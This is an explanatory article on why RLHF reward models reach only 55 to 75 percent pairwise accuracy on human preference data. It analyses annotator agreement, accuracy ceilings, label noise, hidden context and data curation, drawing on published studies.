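# Why reward models predict human preferences only modestly better than chance: noisy labels, absent preferences or missing context

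## What reward model accuracy measures and how high it has been

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. AI developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to steer a language model towards the kinds of answer people like. The scores are useful only to the extent that they predict those choices, with the higher score going to whichever of two responses to the same prompt a person would pick. On pairs kept back from training, reward models have often done this 55 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reason for this low accuracy is disputed, which matters in practice because asking people to choose more carefully would help if they are careless, but not if their choices depend on facts that nobody wrote down.

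Reward model accuracy is measured on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person (the annotator) chose. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response gives a numbered list of factors to consider, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Four annotators compared the two responses and disagreed.

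### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to improve a language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied it to a model that could already summarise Reddit posts. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Collect pairs. The team sampled two summaries of the same post and paid annotators to pick the better one. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
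2. Fit a reward model. They took a copy of the summarising model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it until the chosen summaries tended to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. A model of this sort, with one number per response, is a scalar reward model.
3. Train the policy, which is the language model that learns to earn high reward. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. A penalty holds it near its starting point, because the scores are trustworthy only on text that resembles the training pairs.

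Developers can then collect new pairs from the improved policy and repeat the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is an efficient way to collect pairs because a ranking of nine contains 36. In the third step of both projects, no human judges each output as the policy trains, so the annotators' preferences can reach the policy only through the reward model's score.

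### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A and r(B) for the reward of response B. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

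The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance of being preferred if it leads by 1 point, and an 88 percent chance if it leads by 2. Adding ten points to every response's reward would not change these predictions, so Stiennon and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

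Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can. For each pair it pushes down a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the long necklace answer has a reward of 1.5 and the short one a reward of 0.5. If the annotator chose the long answer, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the short one, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two rewards closer together. Now suppose ten annotators see the pair and seven choose the long answer. The loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 0.85, which corresponds to a 70 percent probability of choosing the long answer. A well-fitted reward model therefore predicts how often annotators choose each answer, as far as this can be inferred from the prompt and the response. Those are its only inputs, so its prediction is the same whoever is choosing.

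### What the accuracy figure counts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs that developers kept back from training and use only for testing) in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the other one. Random guessing would get 50 percent. Accuracy is a cruder measure than the loss because it counts a margin of 0.01 in the right direction as much as a margin of 5.

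A reward model can therefore miss often even when its probabilities are accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic plotted accuracy against the margin and compared the curve with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Under the formula, a model should miss about 27 pairs in 100 at a margin of 1. Good calibration does not show that the model has done all it could and that the fault lies in the pairs, since a useless model that gave every pair 50 percent would also be calibrated.

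A reward model with low accuracy on single pairs can still rank language models well, because errors on individual pairs can largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 13 reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. (Their benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations.) The least accurate, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched the user's vote only 56.6 percent of the time. Yet its scores ranked the 20 language models behind the answers almost as the users' votes did, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two rankings. A simple rule based on length did better on single pairs, at 59.8 percent, but much worse on the ranking, at 0.34. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, similarly found that average rewards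 tracked the quality ratings that annotators gave on a seven-point scale.

### The record on ordinary preferences

The table below lists reward model accuracies on everyday preference data, where annotators or users picked the response they thought was better. All the figures are from before 2025, and the language models that developers build reward models on have improved a great deal since.

| Year | Preference pairs | Pairwise accuracy (guessing: 50%) | Source |
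|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reddit summaries, both from a small supervised model | 70.8% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries, both from a larger supervised model | 69.7% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries, both from a policy after RLHF | 62.3% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2020 | News summaries, with no news in the reward model's preference data | 66.5% | Stiennon and colleagues |
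| 2022 | InstructGPT, annotators who supplied the training choices | 72.4% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, annotators left out of training | 69.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Anthropic dialogues, responses from the starting model | 74% | Bai and colleagues |
| 2022 | Anthropic dialogues, responses preselected by an early reward model | 70% | Bai and colleagues |
| 2022 | Anthropic dialogues, mainly from policies after RLHF (helpfulness only) | 67% | Bai and colleagues |
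| 2024 | Chatbot Arena votes, 13 reward models | 56.6% to 66.6% | Frick and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable because each has its own pairs and annotators, so the fall from 74 percent in 2022 to 66.6 percent in 2024 does not mean that reward models got worse. Within both the summarisation work and the Anthropic work, accuracy drops as the responses get better. Bai and colleagues suggest three causes: telling good responses apart takes more skill, the training data contains fewer of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. The low Chatbot Arena figures fit this pattern, since the answers came from 20 popular models, most of which had already been through some form of RLHF.

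The two InstructGPT rows come from an experiment in which Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was already about 27 points short of 100% on annotators whose choices the model had trained on, and it fell by less than three more points on unfamiliar ones. That counts against the idea that reward models fail mainly because they are tested on unfamiliar annotators, although all the annotators here came from the same pool of contractors.

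The test sets are also easier than they might look. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference, and Frick and colleagues dropped votes for a tie. The errors in those rows are therefore on pairs where somebody stated a preference. Annotators often disagree about such pairs too, which limits how accurate any predictor could be.

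More data and larger models improved accuracy slowly. In the summarisation work, doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the model size added about 1.8. In 2024, Frick and colleagues got 68.6 percent from an ensemble of general language models prompted to act as judges, two points above the best reward model. Five of their 13 reward models did worse than the length rule.

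### Higher scores where the answer is known

Reward models do far better on many tests with a right answer set in advance than they do at predicting human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in summaries, which changes few words but makes the summary false. Their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries was 62 to 71 percent, and a general inability to track who did what can't explain those errors.

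RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, made this sort of test standard. Some of its pairs compare working code with buggy code, and others involve requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. The leaders on the original score in the mid-seventies on the successor, so their scores on the original must be in the nineties.

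Scores on the two benchmarks should be compared with care because RewardBench 2 mostly uses a best-of-four format. In five of its six domains, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must rank the correct one first, so guessing scores 25 percent. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and has its own scoring formula. The best average that Malik and colleagues report is 84.1 percent. Ranking the correct response first means winning three pairwise comparisons, so pairwise accuracy on the best-of-four items is at least as high as the reported score and usually higher. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 56.6 percent on Chatbot Arena votes, averages 75.8 percent on RewardBench 2.

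Pairs with a known right answer can still be hard to judge. Frick and colleagues built pairs from five benchmarks with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding. Each pair had one right and one wrong response by the same language model to the same question. The best reward model averaged 69 percent, and it scored 59 percent on graduate-level science questions. The wrong responses were the language model's natural errors, which can look very much like right answers. For many of the wrong responses in RewardBench 2, the team instead told a model to insert factual errors, or altered the prompt so that the answer would miss the point. The top model there scores 98.4 percent in the domain of answers that miss the point, and 66.3 percent on precise instructions, where the errors are natural. So some of the gap between these benchmarks and the table of everyday preferences comes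 from how obvious the defects are. The rival explanations differ on how much of it comes from everyday pairs having no defect to find.

### Four explanations for one wrong prediction

In the necklace example, suppose an annotator chose the 53-word answer but the reward model scored the 356-word answer higher. This counts as an error for the reward model whether the label was noisy, the annotator had no real preference, or relevant context was missing. All three presumably happen in a large dataset, and the dispute is over how often each one does.

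The disagreement may be due to label noise, which means that the recorded choice differs from the annotator's actual preference because of a slip, haste or misreading. The annotator may have preferred the long list but clicked the wrong button, or may not have read to the end of it. If so, the reward model predicted the annotator's preference correctly, but its prediction counts as an error because the label is wrong.

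Alternatively, neither response was better, and the annotator picked one because the task required a choice. The annotator may have been indifferent because the two responses seemed equally good. The responses may also have seemed incomparable, for example because one was thorough and the other quick, so that neither seemed better but they didn't seem equally good either. In both cases the choice was close to a coin toss, and nobody could have predicted it from the responses, however carefully they read them.

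A third possibility is hidden context, where the preference was real but depended on facts missing from the text. One annotator may picture a shopper standing at the counter and prefer the short answer, while another pictures someone planning a present for next month and prefers the list. Each would make the same choice again tomorrow, but the reward model receives the same ten-word question in both cases.

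Finally, the reward model may have failed to use information that is in the text. A casual ten-word question might be enough to show that a brief reply will do, and a careful reader might mark down the long list as padding. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward models were biased towards longer summaries, and a similar bias would be enough to cause this error. If so, a better model could predict the preference correctly from the same text.

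## How disagreement among annotators limits accuracy

A reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who is judging it, so when annotators disagree, it must mispredict some of their choices. If seven in ten annotators prefer one response, the model can be right about at most seven of them. Averaging this limit over a test set gives the accuracy ceiling, the highest pairwise accuracy any model could reach given only the text. An accuracy of 70 percent is poor if the ceiling is 95 percent, but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 72 percent.

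### From agreement to a ceiling

For a single pair, let p be the share of annotators who would choose response A after reading the text. A model does best by backing the more popular response, which makes it right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Now let m = |2p − 1|, which measures how lopsided the split is. It is 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.4 for a 70–30 split and 1 when everyone agrees. The larger of p and 1 − p is then (1 + m)/2. Writing E[ ] for the average over all pairs in the test set,

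accuracy ceiling = (1 + E[m]) / 2

Nobody observes p directly. What developers usually measure is agreement, G, which is how often two different annotators choose the same response. Both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². These add up to (1 + m²)/2, so

G = (1 + E[m²]) / 2

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for disagreement, (1 − m²)/2 for each pair.

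Because one formula averages m and the other averages m², agreement doesn't determine the ceiling, but it does put limits on it. Since m is never more than 1, m² is never more than m, and the ceiling is at least G. In the other direction, the average of m can't exceed the square root of the average of m², which is √(2G − 1). Therefore

G ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2

The rate at which annotators agree with each other is the lowest value that the ceiling on a model's accuracy can take, because either annotator may make the less popular choice, whereas a good model never does. On a 70–30 split, two annotators agree 58 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.09), but a model that always picks the popular response agrees with each of them 70 percent of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to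 criticise the common practice of treating agreement as the most a model could achieve.

### What 73 percent agreement allows

If two annotators agree 73 percent of the time, a reward model that scores 73 percent could be about 11 points below the highest possible accuracy or already at it, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. If about 84 percent of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, a perfect model would score 84 percent. If annotators are instead unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent, a perfect model would match all the labels in the first group and half in the second, for a total of 73 percent.

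Collecting three choices per pair and scoring the model against the majority distinguishes these cases. With an 84–16 split, the majority of three favours the more popular response with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p = 0.84, or about 93 percent. If annotators instead agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the accuracy ceiling stays the same, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

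| | Every pair splits 84–16 | 46% unanimous, 54% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling against one annotator's choice | 84% | 73% |
| Ceiling against the majority of three | 93% | 73% |

### Agreement in OpenAI's summarisation work

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators picked the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. Annotators agreed with one another 38 percent of the time about which continuation of a story was the most positive, and 46 percent about which summary of a Reddit post was best. The researchers knew the task well and tried to be consistent, but they agreed only 62 percent of the time on the stories and 61 percent on the summaries. They attributed much of the disagreement to the task, because each of the four summaries often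 had some defect and an annotator had to decide which defect mattered least.

For the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues switched mainly to having annotators compare two summaries at a time. They also trained the annotators, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Annotators then agreed 72 percent of the time on the training data. The agreement rates exclude comparisons where anyone expressed indifference. The researchers themselves agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same policy after RLHF, and about 80 percent on the easiest. They agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed misreadings, or it may only have persuaded people to change their answers.

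For pairs with enough labels, the team also took the most common choice of three annotators, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. They present this as a way to get more reliable labels. The increase is also evidence about how annotators' choices split, although the calculation that follows is not the team's.

If two annotators agree on 72 percent of pairs and every pair splits alike, the split is about 83–17. The majority of three annotators then picks the more popular response 92 percent of the time, and a researcher who chooses as annotators do would agree with that majority about 78 percent of the time. If the data instead mixes unanimous pairs with coin tosses, agreement with the majority stays at 72 percent. The measured 77 percent is much closer to the 78 percent expected if all pairs split alike. In general, pooling three choices raises agreement by (E[m²]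 − E[m⁴])/4, where m is the difference between the two responses' shares of annotators' choices. A gain of five points implies an accuracy ceiling of at least about 80 percent. The ceiling would be that low only if roughly a fifth of pairs were coin tosses and the rest split 87–13.

This assumes that researchers choose as annotators do, which is doubtful. In a separate test on summaries from the small supervised model, annotators agreed with researchers 77.7 percent of the time but with one another only 68.6 percent. Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often one annotator agreed with the majority of a group of other annotators, which doesn't involve researchers. The table compares those measurements with the predictions. The low end of each range assumes that annotators all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and the high end assumes that they split in the same proportion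 on every pair.

| Reddit summaries, both from | Two annotators agree | Implied accuracy ceiling | Agreement with the majority of three, predicted | Agreement with a group majority, measured | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a small supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 68.6% to 80.5% | 68.6% to 74.4% | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 70.8% |
| a larger supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 70.8% to 82.2% | 70.8% to 76.9% | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 69.7% |
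| a policy after RLHF | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 60.4% to 72.8% | 60.4% to 64.5% | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 62.3% |

The first row is at the uniform end and the second is about a third of the way up, while the third is too noisy to support much of a conclusion. The groups had at least three members, and larger groups would raise the high predictions a little. On the first set of summaries, the ceiling is probably not far below 80 percent, and the reward model falls several points short of it. Most of the reward model's errors were still unavoidable. Disagreement accounts for 59 to 72 percent of them across the three rows even if the ceilings are as high as the agreement rates allow, and for nearly all of them if the ceilings are as low as possible.

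These figures can't show why annotators disagree. An 83–17 split could mean that everyone prefers the same summary and one recorded choice in six is a random error, or equally that one annotator in six has different taste and would make the same choice if asked again. The agreement rate and the effect of pooling are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires other data, such as the same annotator's choices when shown the pair again.

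### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

With enough votes on each pair, the bounds would be unnecessary, because the votes would reveal p. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes this direct approach for any task with two possible labels. Averaging the minority's share of the votes over all items gives the lowest error rate any model could reach. However, a handful of votes makes people look more united than they are. If annotators are evenly divided on a pair and three of them vote, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise. The minority's share then averages 25 percent, when the true figure is 50. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias always runs in this direction and bounds its size, though the bound is loosest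 for items near 50–50. An accuracy ceiling estimated this way from a few votes therefore tends to be too high.

In *TASTE*, a dataset of graphic design preferences (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The paper reports that a single designer matches the majority of the other four 74.1 percent of the time, and treats this as a ceiling on model accuracy. But its formula divides the number of designers on the larger side by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69 percent by the same formula. Excluding the designer's own vote and counting ties as half a match lowers the figure to about 60 percent.

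Their vote counts also give the agreement rate. Two designers agree on about 58 percent of pairs, which puts the ceiling against one designer's choice between 58 and 69 percent. As in the summarisation data, the votes look more like a uniform split than like unanimity mixed with coin tosses:

| Vote among five designers | Measured | If every pair splits 69–31 | If 15% are unanimous and 85% coin tosses |
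|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% |

Zhu and colleagues give a second limit of 76.7 percent, for a model that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and guesses on the 3–2 votes. A model could exceed this limit too, by doing better than guessing on the 3–2 votes. If pairs really split 69–31, the more popular image wins a 3–2 vote 69 percent of the time, and a perfect model would match the panel's majority on about 83 percent of pairs. The small model they trained on the designers' choices scores 61.1 percent, about as well as one designer predicts the other four, which may be far below the best possible score.

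They also argue that their designers don't belong to camps with opposed tastes, because the majority's preferences seldom run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). But there would also be no circles if three of the five designers shared one ranking and the other two shared its reverse, because the majority would always follow the three.

Methods of correcting for too few votes per text give different results. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several of them on texts that an average of 3.4 annotators each had labelled with emotions. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the lowest possible error was estimated at 25.8 percent from the raw vote shares and 39.1 percent with a standard correction for small samples. Adjusting the raw figure for careless labels lowered it to 19.7 percent. One classifier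 had an error rate of 38.8 percent on the same task. The estimated share of its errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 percent depending on the method, so at least one method overestimates. The only claim that held up in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

Preference datasets often have only one annotator's choice per pair, which doesn't show how other annotators would have split. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected a single choice so they could get through as many pairs as possible.

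### Whether a plateau below 70 percent rules out shared preferences

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, drew the much stronger conclusion from accuracy scores that there is no unified human preference. They collected 10,794 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on prompts where taste matters more than technical accuracy, such as creative writing. They tested seven reward models on held-out votes, an evaluation they call DailyBench. The models scored from 59.0 to 84.1 percent on RewardBench 2, but averaged only 60.0 to 68.7 percent on the users' votes. Jia and colleagues noted that other work puts human agreement at 70 to 80 percent, and they based their conclusion on an estimate that preferences on such prompts divide roughly 70 to 30.

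These numbers are inconsistent, because if every pair split 70–30, two people would agree 58 percent of the time, well below the cited range. Agreement of 70 percent implies a ceiling on accuracy between 70 and 82 percent, and agreement of 80 percent implies one between 80 and 89. At either agreement rate, even the best of the seven models had room to improve, possibly a lot. The cited agreement rates also come from other datasets. Jia and colleagues couldn't measure agreement on the LMArena pairs, because each vote comes from the user who wrote the prompt and they had no second vote on the same pair from somebody with the same purpose.

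A plateau among existing models is weak evidence of a ceiling. The best model's score shows only that the ceiling is at least about that high. The seven models also came from just two developers and may share the same weaknesses. Even a ceiling of exactly 70 percent wouldn't show that people want different things, because users with identical preferences would produce the same ceiling if they recorded the wrong choice 30 percent of the time.

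Jia and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the plateau. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suggest reasons why someone might prefer each response in a pair, then checked whether the reasons for winning responses formed a different cluster from the reasons for losing ones. The match between clusters and outcomes was 0.001, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no single quality, such as detail or brevity, wins across all prompts. But everyone could still want detail on one prompt and brevity on another. Stronger evidence comes from a small check in which two annotators read 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92 percent of cases. Two acceptable responses can still differ in quality, but a user may have little reason to prefer either.

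## The view that annotators make mistakes

When two annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, one of them may be wrong. On this view, most pairs have a better response, and nearly everyone would pick it after reading carefully and checking the facts. Annotators sometimes pick the worse one because they are rushed or tired, misread something, or can't verify what a response claims.

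Many comparisons probably do have a right answer. For *HelpSteer2*, a preference dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate responses separately for helpfulness and correctness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.94. The same person gave both, so one probably influenced the other, but annotators apparently cared a great deal about whether an answer was right. They can't always tell whether it is, and the team left out prompts containing code because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them.

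Annotators also misread what they are judging. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, because someone who already knows the story can overlook an ambiguity in the summary.

### How random mistakes lower the score

Let a be the share of test pairs on which the reward model favours the response that annotators really prefer, and let e be the share of test labels that random mistakes have flipped. The model matches a label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

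measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 90 percent of the time therefore scores 70 percent when a quarter of the test labels are flipped. The same formula can be written as

measured accuracy − 1/2 = (a − 1/2)(1 − 2e)

Flipping a fraction e of labels at random multiplies the model's measured lead over guessing by 1 − 2e. With a quarter of labels flipped, a 40-point lead falls to 20 points. This assumes that mistakes are equally common on the pairs the model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. If annotators make mistakes mostly on hard pairs, where the model is also more often wrong, the lead shrinks less.

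The last column of the table assumes that all annotators prefer the same response and make their mistakes independently.

| Labels flipped | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Score of a perfect model | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 20% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 25% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| 30% | 66% | 70% | 58% |
| 40% | 58% | 60% | 52% |

Some real agreement rates fit this well. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63 percent of the time, which matches a flip rate of 25 percent. On the first set of Reddit summaries, OpenAI's annotators agreed 68.6 percent of the time, which implies that about 20 percent of labels were flipped. The reward model's 70.8 percent agreement on those pairs would then mean it was actually right about 84 percent of the time. Differences in taste would fit these rates equally well, so they don't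 show that anyone made a mistake.

Random mistakes are a poor explanation for the lowest scores. Some reward models scored below 60 percent on Chatbot Arena votes. If such a model correctly predicted users' actual preferences 90 percent of the time, nearly 40 percent of the votes would have to be mistakes. Two users with the same preferences would then agree only slightly more often than chance.

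### Random and one-sided errors in training

Mistakes in the training labels cause a different problem. Suppose 88 percent of annotators prefer response A, which corresponds to a margin of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, A's share falls to 69 percent and its margin to 0.8, but A is still ahead. The preferred response stays ahead in every pair as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with enough data the best ranking of responses is the same as with clean labels.

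Training on noisy labels takes much more data. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, each label's lead over chance is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. Training therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is four times as many at a flip rate of 25 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

One-sided errors don't average out. Suppose 70 percent of annotators would prefer the short necklace answer on a careful reading, but 30 percent of them skim both answers and click the long one because it looks thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The short answer then gets only 49 percent of the votes, and collecting more labels only strengthens the model's prediction that the long answer is better. Confident false claims that annotators can't check would bias the labels in the same way.

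One-sided errors may not lower measured accuracy, however. Test labels from the same annotators contain the same bias, so a model that has learned to favour long answers is marked correct for doing so. A low accuracy score is therefore least likely to reveal the mistakes that most harm training.

Whether annotators' errors are one-sided depends on what influences them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. They may have favoured whichever response they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. A reward model scores each response without information about its position on the annotator's screen. If developers randomise the order, a bias towards the second position therefore acts like random flips, but a bias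 towards length does not, because length is a property of the response being scored.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured the effect of random errors by flipping training labels in four public preference datasets. They trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data and conclude that performance holds up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are flipped.

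Their own figures suggest that the decline starts earlier. At 30 percent, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages understate the loss, because a model that peaks at 70 percent accuracy would keep 71 percent of its peak by guessing. If such a model kept 93 percent of its peak, the typical result, its accuracy would fall from 70 to 65 percent, and it would lose a quarter of its lead over guessing. The worst result, for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, would mean a fall to 55 percent.

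In line with the theory, the models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50 percent as more labels were flipped, and the models did not become confident in the wrong response. This shift took fewer flips with Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena votes than with the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with, but sincere disagreement among annotators would make labels just as sensitive to flips.

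If flipping 30 percent of training labels typically lowers accuracy by about five points, removing the random errors already present should raise it by only a few. Random errors in test labels explain more of the low scores, since flipping 25 percent of those labels lowers the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90 percent of the time to 70 percent.

### Using reward models to find wrong labels

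When each pair has only one label, the data don't show which labels are mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to find wrong labels by checking them against reward models' scores. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had been trained on those labels.

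The team then sorted the training data by average margin, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a new model on each.

- The lowest two parts produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Reversing the labels in these parts made them useful, and the team calls them incorrect.
- The next two parts produced models that were right about half the time. The team calls these pairs ambiguous. In one example a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. The average margin was 0.003.
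- The remaining parts produced models that did much better than guessing.

This is weaker evidence of mistakes than it seems. A negative average margin means the ten models, on average, disagreed with the pair's label, so the figure of a quarter is their combined error rate on the training data. A model trained only on labels that contradict the general pattern will learn the opposite pattern, whether those labels are mistakes or the sincere choices of a minority.

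GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, labelled the held-out pairs again as a more independent check. It agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4 percent of those with margins near zero, and only 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest. Many labels in the lowest group are therefore probably wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models could both favour responses that the annotators did not.

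The models trained on uncorrected labels were the best at predicting the original held-out labels, which is further evidence against the view that the contradicted labels were random mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call this overfitting to noise, but memorising random mistakes in the training set would not help a model predict the labels of held-out pairs. More likely, the models had learned a pattern that recurs throughout the dataset, such as a one-sided error or a real preference, and the corrections removed it.

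### Training on better labels

If mistakes are the main problem, careful annotation should produce better reward models. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, Nvidia used at least three annotators per response and added two more when their ratings were far apart. It clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings closest together. The final dataset has roughly 10,000 pairs and excludes about half of all annotations. Wang, Dong and colleagues then trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three other datasets.

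| Training data | RewardBench | Its hard chat questions | Older preference test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 73.9% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer (the earlier version) | 66.1% | 59.7% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 had an advantage of 10 to 23 points on RewardBench, where the right answers are set in advance, but none on the older preference sets. Errors in the older test labels can't fully explain this, because even if a quarter of those labels were flipped, a real improvement of ten points would still show up as five.

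The gain on RewardBench may not come from cleaner labels either, because HelpSteer2 also has different prompts from the other datasets and responses from stronger models than its predecessor. Such differences can matter more than the number of pairs. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset produced better RewardBench results than 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, improved the prediction of human choices. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. Language models labelled more pairs after seeing similar examples that humans had verified. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without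 human help.

A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the result, beat an earlier model with 70 billion on five of seven benchmarks. One of the five was the set of Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues had used, on which the smaller model scored 67.6 percent and the larger one 64.2. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 77.3 percent on those votes, up from 62.2 percent for the team's previous reward model of the same size and Llama family. The low scores of 2024 were therefore well below the accuracy reward models can reach, and fewer than a quarter of those votes can be unpredictable slips.

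The improvement may not extend to questions of taste. The 8-billion-parameter model ties on RewardBench 2 with the best of the models that Jia and colleagues tested, and none of those models predicted more than 68.7 percent of users' votes on more subjective prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the human work mattered. They started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks and had the same annotators curate three similar batches of additional pairs under different conditions.

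| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before curation, models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. Having people reread the text helped little, while guidance and tools for checking claims helped much more. The mistakes that mattered here seem to have come more from annotators being unable to verify claims than from carelessness. But most of the benchmarks have right answers set in advance, and fact-checking would help most on those.

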